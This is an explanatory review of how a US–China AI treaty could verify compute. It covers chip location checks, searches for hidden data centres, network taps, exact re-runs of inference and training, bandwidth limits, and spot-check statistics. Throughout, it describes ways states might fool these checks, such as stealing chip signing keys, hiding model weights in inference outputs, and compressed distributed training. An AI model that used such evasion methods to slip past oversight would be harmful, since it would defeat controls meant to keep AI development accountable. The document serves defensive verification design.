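When IAPS published Brass and Aarne's report in 2024, governments had no reliable way to learn where exported chips had ended up. The report compared three methods of locating them. Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres, but an attacker can fake its signals with equipment costing about $200. Wi-Fi and mobile phone signals are also easy to manipulate. Timing is harder to fake but is only precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They intended it to catch smugglers and expected it to deter most of them, but said technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate it.

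Later accounts suggested that the method was practical. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that a firmware update would be enough to add it to NVIDIA's chips, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that reports on the condition of each GPU. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates location from the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. The service can check a chip's signed measurements daily or on demand, but NVIDIA says this works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100.

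On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would make its location verification tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company did not say when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that declines. The tool runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, by NVIDIA's unaudited count. Voltgrid also cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that locating a chip by timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

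Congress has moved in the same direction. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

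Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.

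That wording leaves a wide choice of mechanisms. Under the March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator who can predict an audit can move chips before it. The March text also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

Neither the law nor the product would verify a treaty in its current form. Both cover American chips abroad, but China would want evidence about chips inside the United States, and both sides would want evidence about chips that Chinese companies make. The parties would also have to replace NVIDIA's timing servers with landmarks they both trusted.

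### Why someone still has to see the chip

A timing check locates the device that holds the signing key, which may not be the chip itself. If a state extracted the keys from 1,000 chips, it could load them into cheap computers at the declared site and move the chips somewhere else. Every reply would still arrive on time with a valid signature. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem for remote location checks. They are unsure how well chips such as the H100 protect their keys, and expect a better-protected generation to take at least two years to develop.

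A badly designed location check could fail even if no one steals any keys. According to the design document, most accelerators cannot run the location protocol themselves, so the server's CPU runs it for them. If a landmark timed only the CPU's reply, it would locate the CPU, and the accelerator could be in another country. The timed reply must therefore include the accelerator's own signature on the nonce.

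Some researchers would identify a chip by its physical quirks as well as, or instead of, its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and it perfectly distinguished two GPUs, but they were different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder task of telling apart thousands of chips of the same model.

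Fingerprints have another weakness as proof of location. Measuring one full set of timings on a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, but a useful location check has to finish within about a millisecond. The owner might therefore answer the location check from one machine and produce the fingerprint on another. An owner who controls the whole server might also be able to replay old timings.

An inspector could settle the question by disconnecting a server from its network, so that it cannot forward requests to a chip elsewhere, then sending a nonce from a portable device and checking that the server's chip signs it with the registered key. The inspector would choose which chips to test, and cameras and seals would guard the rest until the next visit. Remote timing would then serve as a cheap alarm. Brass and Aarne note that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay may mean that someone has moved it,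 though a change in network routing can also alter the delay.

### Chips that never receive a request

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public data to estimate how many chips a state could leave undeclared. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify.

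Knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch identified data centres that hold only 15% of the total, about three million chips. A treaty could locate more, because Epoch looked only for large sites and could not require owners to answer questions. Most owners would declare their chips when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would be as large as one state's whole declared stock in the running example.

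Satellites are the obvious way to search for undeclared data centres because they don't need permission from the state being searched. Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that buildings of that size rarely have. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. An automated classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all the smaller ones.

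The table lists their description of each size of site alongside the time a site that size would need to complete a forbidden run at the H100's peak rate. Real runs would take about twice as long.

| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
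| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years | 320 years |

Under a threshold of 10²⁷, a state that wanted to finish within four months would have to hide a site ten times larger than the satellite limit, whereas under a threshold of 10²⁴ it could use a shipping container.

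### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a method stops working its enforcement breaking point. They argue that detection reaches this point before the other parts of a control regime, because the smaller a hidden data centre can be, the more ordinary buildings resemble it. Monitoring declared chips gets more expensive as the threshold falls, because more operators become able to break the rules, but inspectors still know where each chip is. Tracking new chips also still works at a lower threshold, because each one comes from one of a handful of factories. A secret factory for less advanced chips might eventually become possible, but it would be bigger and easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

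Electricity records are more useful for finding large undeclared data centres than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to visit, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, a hidden site would also blend in with millions of shops, cold stores and other businesses that draw power around the clock. Even at 10 megawatts, investigators would have to distinguish data centres from cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. Without that rate, inspectors cannot estimate how many legitimate sites they would have to visit for each violation they found.

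The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain. It comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. But it applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site, and a state could generate its own power or put the cooling plant under a factory roof. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

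Their analysis considers each site separately, which may be too optimistic. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are learning to train a single model across several distant data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would together match the 100,000-chip cluster in the table, but each would fall below the satellite limit. Satellites would then offer much less protection, even under a threshold of 10²⁷.

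### Following chips, money and people

For this reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. The supply chain depends on a few companies: three make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, one makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Auditors could compare these suppliers' output with the register. If a packaging plant finished 500,000 accelerators in a year and only 490,000 appeared on the register, auditors would know that 10,000 were missing. They wouldn't know where the missing chips were, but they would have a list of buyers to question.

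The method works best for future production because customs and sales records for older chips are incomplete, and smugglers have falsified some. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Chips hidden before a treaty began would gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones. But algorithmic progress would let the same chips train more capable models each year, so the hidden chips might remain dangerous.

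Intelligence services can look for traces that satellites miss. Monitoring internet traffic may reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, and a careful state could cut the site off from the internet altogether. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion, so they can only be used to confirm a tip. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of specialists able to build frontier models or design chips, because a secret project would need some of them and their colleagues might notice they were gone.

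The first tip about undeclared chips may well come from a person. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected from illegal chip exporters and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A treaty could also offer rewards, but it couldn't rely on fines to fund them, because a government that hid its own cluster would be unlikely to fine itself. The other party or the joint secretariat would have to pay the informant, and would probably have to get them out of the country as well. Small sites are again harder to find, because fewer people could report them. A container with 100 chips needs only a few technicians.

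## Checking what the chips were computing

To find out what the chips computed last week, the verifier needs a record from that week that the operator cannot rewrite, and a way to test whether the record is true. Attestations and location checks don't show what a chip has computed, and the chip's memory holds only the current job.

### Training transcripts

Much of the later work builds on *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. In his scheme, a chip's firmware occasionally logs a hash of the model weights in memory. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and a series of saved weights called checkpoints. Inspectors read the logs from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which transcript accounts for each hash. The inspectors can then re-run the training between two neighbouring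 checkpoints to check whether the first leads to the second.

A hash that matches no transcript suggests an undeclared run. A valid transcript shows how much compute a declared run used. Re-running only part of a run reduces the compute needed to check it. If a run of 10²⁴ operations had 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running one segment would take 10²¹ operations, or a little under three hours on 100 H100s at peak speed.

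Shavit presented this as a set of technical problems. For example, nobody had shown that a developer could not forge a transcript, such as by leaving forbidden data out of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on that problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They had the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training. They also used the fact that a model briefly predicts data unusually well just after training on it, which lets a verifier test whether the listed data was used. Their methods caught every attack known at the time from research on such proofs, but a state could still invent a new one.

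The other problem was that the scheme depends on logging firmware to take accurate snapshots inside a chip that the suspect owns. FlexHEG would use a separate processor for this, but it is still a design. Several researchers have since moved the recording out of the chip.

### Recording evidence outside the chip

The most detailed design of this kind is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a draft working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with AI risk. Cankaya invites corrections to the draft. He assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to cheat and the verifier is just as keen to steal their secrets. He proposes recording everything and auditing random samples afterwards.

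The recording happens on the network. A data centre typically has a very fast internal network, which carries the numbers that chips exchange while working on one job, and a slower outer network, which carries prompts, replies and files. Cankaya would divide an inference site into pods of a few hundred accelerators each and put a network tap, which copies passing traffic, on each pod's outer link. All other routes in and out of the pod would have to be closed.

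The tap only groups the packets, computes a hash of each group and sends the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic, so no confidential data leaves the building. Each hash is a commitment, because the prover cannot later alter the traffic without changing its hash. The tap would use fixed circuits and no software, which would leave hackers little to attack.

Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass, meaning each time the chips run data through a model. He argues that totals, such as the share of compute that went to training, would reveal too little about covert work. A treaty that only required states to declare large training runs could work with less detail. Even then, the totals would be reliable only if the individual jobs were reported accurately, so a verifier would have to be able to test some of those jobs.

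He also wants a system that technicians can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using off-the-shelf parts, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more cautious about timing. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing narrow-purpose verification hardware.

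### One request, from cable to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot running in a monitored pod to summarise a letter, and the model replies with 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The request is invented, but the steps follow Cankaya's design. Let *B*₁ be the packet group containing the prompt, *B*₂ to *B*₅ the groups containing the reply, and *H* the hash function.

1. **Capture.** The tap copies the five groups as they pass, computes *h*ᵢ = *H*(*B*ᵢ) for each and sends out *h*₁ to *h*₅. Both states store the hashes and note when they arrived.
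2. **Claim.** The operator adds an entry to a manifest, its own account of what the hashes stand for. The entry links *h*₁ to *h*₅ to a prompt *x*, a reply *y*, a model *M* and the technical settings *c*.
3. **Selection.** A week later, the verifier picks *h*₄ at random and challenges a stretch of hashes around it, long enough to include the whole exchange.
4. **Check of the record.** The operator loads *B*₁ to *B*₅ into a sealed auditing room in the same building. Computers there hash each group again and compare the results with *h*₁ to *h*₅.
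5. **Re-run.** The computers check that *M* is on the list of permitted models, run it on the prompt and obtain a reply *y*′ = *M*(*x*, *c*).
6. **Comparison.** If *y*′ = *y*, the computers report that the challenged hashes are in order. Only this verdict leaves the room.

Suppose that the pod was sending out part of a newly trained model disguised as a chatbot's reply. The tap would have hashed the data like any other traffic, so the operator could not replace it with a genuine chatbot reply a week later. The operator would have to name a permitted model and a prompt that together produced exactly that data, and would almost certainly fail.

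Under Cankaya's scheme, an operator who cannot produce data that matches the hash fails the check outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different reply, the two states have to investigate, because the operator may have lied about the job or recorded a setting wrongly, or the equipment may be faulty. Cankaya leaves the procedure for that investigation to negotiators.

### Work that never crosses the tap

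A tap records only traffic that crosses the edge of the pod. At peak speed, a pod of 300 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, and its chips could exchange all their gradients on the internal network. The tap would record nothing unusual until the operator tried to send the finished model out. A single pod would need more than a century to reach 10²⁷ operations, so this gap matters mainly if the treaty sets a low threshold.

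The first safeguard is to make the finished model hard to remove. Guards would control who enters and what they carry, and sensors would monitor for radio signals and sound. Someone could still send data by radio or through the power cables, so Cankaya recommends filters on the power lines and jammers that drown out faint signals. He thinks holding secret channels below kilobits a second is much more achievable than blocking every bit, and nearly as good for large files. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which would take about 35 years to send at one kilobit a second.

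The operator could also leave the new model in the pod and use it there. Its replies would then have to cross the tap, and a re-run with a permitted model would not reproduce them.

Resource accounting addresses the hidden training more directly. Re-running sampled jobs shows how much computing the declared work needed, and the verifier can compare this with the pod's capacity. If the declared replies needed 60% of that capacity, the operator has to account for the other 40%. Cankaya only sketches this safeguard, although much depends on it.

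The verifier can also test what a machine holds in memory. It might ask for a random piece of the data the operator claims to have loaded, with a deadline too short to fetch it from elsewhere. Reading ordinary memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, whereas a fast request to another server takes one or two microseconds. To wipe a machine, the verifier fills its memory with random data and then asks for samples to confirm that no room remains for anything else. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes to wipe a pod's working memory and hours to wipe its drives. As far as he knows, nobody has shown that such a timing test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

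### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya advises the field to stop looking for a processor that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control laboratories spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting warheads, and by his account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

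In his design, each state relies on its own devices and checks what the other's devices send. The verifier supplies the tap, so the prover will worry that it might smuggle out secrets. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The prover's equipment then converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and changes the timing before sending it on. This removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. The verifier will worry about what that equipment did, so a second splitter sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's device for comparison.

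Both states therefore need to trust only simple physical parts, such as glass fibres, one-way links and enclosures. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope or take random samples to a laboratory.

The auditing room uses the same idea for the re-runs. It holds at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. Within each set, a small, carefully checked computer withholds the operator's claimed answer from a fast commercial accelerator and passes it only the inputs. Even a tampered accelerator cannot copy an answer it never received, so it can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

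This is a good argument that the parties don't need a chip they both trust. Each still needs devices it trusts, and the verifier's devices have to stay trustworthy for years inside a rival's building. Cankaya accepts that this requires constant physical monitoring. The three sets of computers protect against a flaw only if they don't share it. Some parts don't yet exist in a suitable form, including a hardwired device to strip hidden messages from packet headers. The most advanced prototype of that device uses a reprogrammable switch. Because mismatched results block the verdict, either state could stall an audit by making its own computers produce a mismatch, so the treaty would need a limit on such faults.

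Cankaya also considers replacing the auditing room with zero-knowledge proofs, with which the operator could show mathematically that a permitted model produced the recorded reply, without revealing the model or the data. The proofs are slow. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, the generation before the H100, to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. But the operator would have to prove only the jobs that the verifier picked, and 100 A100s could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation.

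### Getting the same numbers twice

The comparison in the last step works only if an honest re-run gives the same answer. On AI chips it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they go, so the result depends on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, since the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1.

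A model adds up thousands of products at every step, and the order in which the chips add them depends on conditions at the time. A different order usually changes the result only slightly. But if two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, that slight change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply will then differ too.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, an earlier paper by Cankaya, proposes to reproduce the rounding instead of preventing it. The operator has to avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. It also has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size, a single number, changes while the system is running. With this information, another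 computer can add the numbers in the original order, even if it contains different chips. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, using software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic but is not optimised for speed.

*Verde* gets identical results from several types of NVIDIA GPU by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process than the formats most AI work uses. *DiFR* (2025) allows results to differ slightly and tests whether the differences are larger than normal rounding would produce. In its experiments, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether an operator had secretly swapped a model for a cheaper, compressed version.

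A statistical test still lets an operator hide some messages, because the operator can choose among several replies that would all pass. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much information could be hidden this way. For a model with 30 billion parameters, its detector cut that to below 0.5% of the original amount, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Cankaya prefers an exact match because it would leave the operator no choice of replies.

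### Re-running a training step

Whether training can be re-run as efficiently as inference is still disputed. The demonstration with Qwen3 4B covered inference, but Cankaya expects the same approach to work for training without burdensome restrictions, since both consist of the same basic arithmetic.

Training is harder to check in practice because the calculation uses many more chips. In each step, thousands of chips compute gradients and add them together, so the record must include the order of those sums across the whole cluster. Chips also fail, and each interruption to Meta's Llama 3 run could have led the operator to change which chips did what. The record would have to include every such change. A rounding error in one step also affects all later steps, but the verifier can limit this by starting each re-run from a committed checkpoint, as Shavit proposed.

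The larger difference is that a training step takes far more computation to re-run. Re-running the 400-token reply on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 8 × 10¹³ operations, which an H100 at peak speed completes in less than a tenth of a second. A training run of 10²⁷ operations might consist of a million steps, each taking 10²¹ operations, more than ten million times as many as the reply. To re-run a step, the verifier would also need the training state from just before it, roughly 10 to 20 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

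A verifier could re-run one chip's share of a step instead of the whole step, but the operator would then have to commit to the intermediate results as well. For DeepSeek-R1, the gradients from a single step take up about 1.3 terabytes. Storing them for a million steps would take more than an exabyte (a million terabytes), so in practice the operator would have to recreate them on request. This again requires training that produces the same numbers when repeated.

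Sceptics add that repeatable training would burden everyone, because engineers change their software constantly and would have to test every new version to check that it still gives repeatable results. If repeatable training slowed the monitored chips badly, developers would have a reason to move serious work to unmonitored ones. Two companies' experience suggests that the slowdown can be small. DeepSeek reportedly uses repeatable methods in its production training with minimal slowdown, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reportedly puts the slowdown at 5%.

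Those figures suggest only that a company can repeat its own training on its own chips. A treaty verifier would have to repeat it in an auditing room, possibly on other hardware, without trusting the company's software. Cankaya's untrusted accelerators would help, because the auditing room could contain the same type of chip as the original cluster.

### What the prototypes have shown

The simplest prototype measures how much data the chips exchange, without examining its content. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart had proposed, which is high enough for text replies but too low for gradients. For DeepSeek-R1, they estimate that training requires about 100 billion bytes a second between groups of chips and inference only about one million.

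The test cluster had two servers with two A100s each. In one comparison, training sent about one gigabyte a second between the servers, while inference sent about ten kilobytes, a 100,000-fold difference. Generating images came closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. Generating text and short videos required less.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with a method called DiLoCo. Each server trained by itself for 500 steps before the two exchanged updates, which cut the total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, sending that much would still take about 28 hours. They conclude that the limit withstands this kind of evasion.

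Better compression could weaken that conclusion. The Covenant-72B project, which trained a model on computers in different places, compressed each update 146-fold and exchanged one only every 30 steps. If the same compression worked for a model with a trillion parameters, each update would be about 27 gigabytes. At ten seconds a step, the chips would compute for five minutes and then take more than seven hours to send the update. Under a looser limit of ten megabytes a second, sending would take about 46 minutes, so training would run roughly ten times slower than normal instead of about ninety times. However, the project linked only about 20 copies of its model, and nobody knows how well the method would work with thousands.

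The limit would also make loading models slow. A server has to load a model before running it, and a 140-gigabyte file would take 39 hours at one megabyte a second. The treaty would need an exception for loading models, which a cheating operator could use to move new weights. One remedy would be to exempt only files whose hashes match a list of permitted models.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype is far from a real deployment. The monitoring program ran on the servers under test, so a state could falsify its reports. Half a dozen workloads on four GPUs are also too few to estimate how often the alarm would go off by mistake in a large data centre. The experiment does establish that training and inference differ enough for a crude limit to be useful.

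In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering company Amodo Design gives an example of a claim worth proving, which is that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training". In 2026 Amodo built prototypes of physical network taps. It also used programmable network cards to build a bandwidth limiter for a single server tray, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Amodo is still testing whether passive splitters work reliably at the speeds of the internal networks, which will determine whether taps can cover training traffic at a reasonable price.

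Amodo's first memory wipe reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Operators could shorten the wipe considerably by keeping drives out of the racks, since working memory is much faster to fill than drives.

Nobody has yet combined these parts into a system and let a capable opponent attack it. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let them turn the data centres back on.

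Company records could provide weaker evidence sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) develops Lifland's proposal for compute disclosures. Each company would log every workload with its chip-hours, type of chip, user, model and purpose, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that stricter audits could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure, an estimate they have not tested. In the running example, 6% of a million chips is 60,000. At peak speed, those chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in less than five hours but would need more than six months for 10²⁷.

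### Inference only, or verified training

Because inference is much easier to check than training, the *AI 2040* verification plan, from the AI Futures Project, recommends first verifying that monitored chips do only inference, and adding verified training later. The plan calls for removing the fast network between racks, limiting traffic on the remaining network, wiping memory regularly and recomputing a sample of the outputs.

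| | Inference-only verification | Training verification |
|---|---|---|
| What monitored chips may do | Run permitted models | Also train within agreed limits |
| What a re-run tests | Whether a permitted model gives the recorded reply | Whether the declared data and settings lead from one saved state to the next |
| Computing for one re-run, in the examples above | Less than a second on one chip | About three hours on 100 chips for a full step |
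| Rules it suits | A halt to training, or an inference-only rule | A cap, or a duty to declare large runs |
| Main weakness | Lawful inference can support training elsewhere | A forged transcript, and large amounts of data to store or recreate |

Checking that chips ran only inference may not require the verifier to read the operator's code. Reuter and colleagues (2026) suggest testing whether each output can be reproduced from a fixed model with a small amount of input and computing. About two megabytes of input are enough for a million tokens of text. Reproducing a training step also requires the training run's saved state, which is several million times larger, so the verifier could rule out training by capping the size of each re-run.

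In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, published on 1 December, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach, though she considers it useful and wants the work to continue. She also doesn't argue for rushing into training verification, which she describes as arguably more demanding. But she points out that training verification would allow some training to continue, whereas inference-only verification supports a coordinated global pause.

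Her distinction matters for the running example, where the two states may train as much as they like if they declare it. A verifier that could check only inference could not check the declared runs, but it could still narrow the search. If a state assigned 100,000 of its million chips to declared training and put the other 900,000 in pods with slow links, the verifier could use less intensive checks on the pods and save the more intensive ones for the 100,000.

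Reinforcement learning is another reason for caution. In this kind of training, a model produces many trial answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the answers is ordinary inference and can take up much of the computing. A state could therefore generate trial answers on monitored chips, which would look lawful to any inspector, and adjust the weights on a much smaller hidden cluster. It would then have to move the answers to the hidden cluster and the new weights back to the monitored chips.

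*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers limits that would block this traffic. One is to wipe memory every few minutes, so that the operator cannot finish loading new weights before the next wipe erases them. Another is to make re-runs so exact that an operator can hide less than 0.01% of the original amount of information in its outputs. The essay estimates that either measure would probably make training with current methods infeasible, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI was speeding up the research.

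Published results fall well short of both targets. Amodo's wipe took about a day instead of a few minutes, and the detector for hidden messages reached 0.5%, about 50 times the target. Exact re-runs could meet the second target if they work on large models in daily use.

### Chips that cannot train

An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" would reduce the checking needed by making new accelerators able to run models but not train them. The verifier would then have to establish what kind of chips a building contained, but would have much less need to know what each chip had done every hour.

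A chip that is good at inference can usually train as well, because computing a gradient consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as producing a reply. Designers could prevent training by fixing a model's weights permanently in the circuits, but the owner would then have to replace the chip to use a better model. A chip that accepts only approved model files would be more flexible, but both states would have to trust the lock inside it that enforces the restriction. Cankaya's design tries to avoid this kind of trust. If states did rely on such a lock, laboratories could at least take random chips apart to look for a way around it.

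Inference-only chips would also leave existing chips unchanged. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for flexHEG suggests that older chips remain useful for frontier work for about three or four years after a new type takes over. During that time, a state could use its new chips to produce trial answers for reinforcement learning and its old chips to adjust the weights. If it had replaced 900,000 of its million chips, the verifier would still have to check the work of the other 100,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in four months.

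## How many spot-checks are enough, and who chooses them

The verifier cannot check all the work of a million declared chips, so it has to check a sample. The sample size depends on the smallest violation the treaty must catch, how long the violation lasts, and how reliably a single check would recognise it.

### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose the verifier picks a chip at random from the register, at a random moment, and checks what it is doing. Let *f* be the share of chips that the state misuses, *t* the share of the time for which it misuses them, and *s* the chance that a check recognises misuse in progress. One check then exposes the state with probability *f* × *t* × *s*, or *fts* for short, and misses with probability 1 − *fts*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *fts*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

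*P* = 1 − (1 − *fts*)ⁿ

In the running example, a state that misuses 10,000 of its million chips around the clock has *f* = 0.01 and *t* = 1. If every check detects misuse, the verifier needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching it. If the state misuses those chips only a tenth of the time, and a check shows only what a chip is doing at that moment, the verifier needs about 3,000. For a 95% chance, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by *fts*.

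| Violation (with *s* = 1) | *fts* | Checks for 50% | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips all the time | 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 10,000 chips all the time | 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10,000 chips a tenth of the time, or 1,000 all the time | 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1,000 chips a tenth of the time | 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The weakest assumption is *s* = 1. A chip running a forbidden job on approved firmware passes an ordinary attestation, so *s* is close to zero and extra requests achieve almost nothing. The table is of little use until the verifier has evidence about the workload. The formula also assumes that the state has not found a way to defeat every check at once.

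The 95% target is a convention. Plant-health inspectors commonly use 99% for plants meant for planting and between 80% and 95% for fruit, vegetables or cut flowers, according to guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO). NAPPO also warns that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level.

A treaty could instead base its target chance of detection on what would deter cheating. Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography, a cheat who wants to stay hidden gives up once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose four times what it hoped to gain, any chance above 25% would be enough, and 29 checks would provide that against 10,000 misused chips. But the verifier can only guess how much its rival stands to lose or gain. A government that expected a decisive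 advantage from one secret model might accept almost any penalty, in which case the checks could warn the other side but not deter the cheating.

### Sampling from a finite stock

The formula above allows the verifier to pick the same chip twice. With a fixed list and no repeats, each honest chip that the verifier rules out makes the next pick slightly more likely to find a misused one. The IAEA (1982) gives a sample-size formula for this case in the statistics part of its safeguards manual:

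*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(*x*/*M*))

*N* is the number of items, *x* the amount of nuclear material in each, *M* the amount that inspectors must not miss, and β the accepted chance of missing it. *M*/*x* is the number of items a cheat would have to falsify. In the manual's example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium each. Inspectors must check 470 items to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,500 kilograms, or 75 items' worth, are missing.

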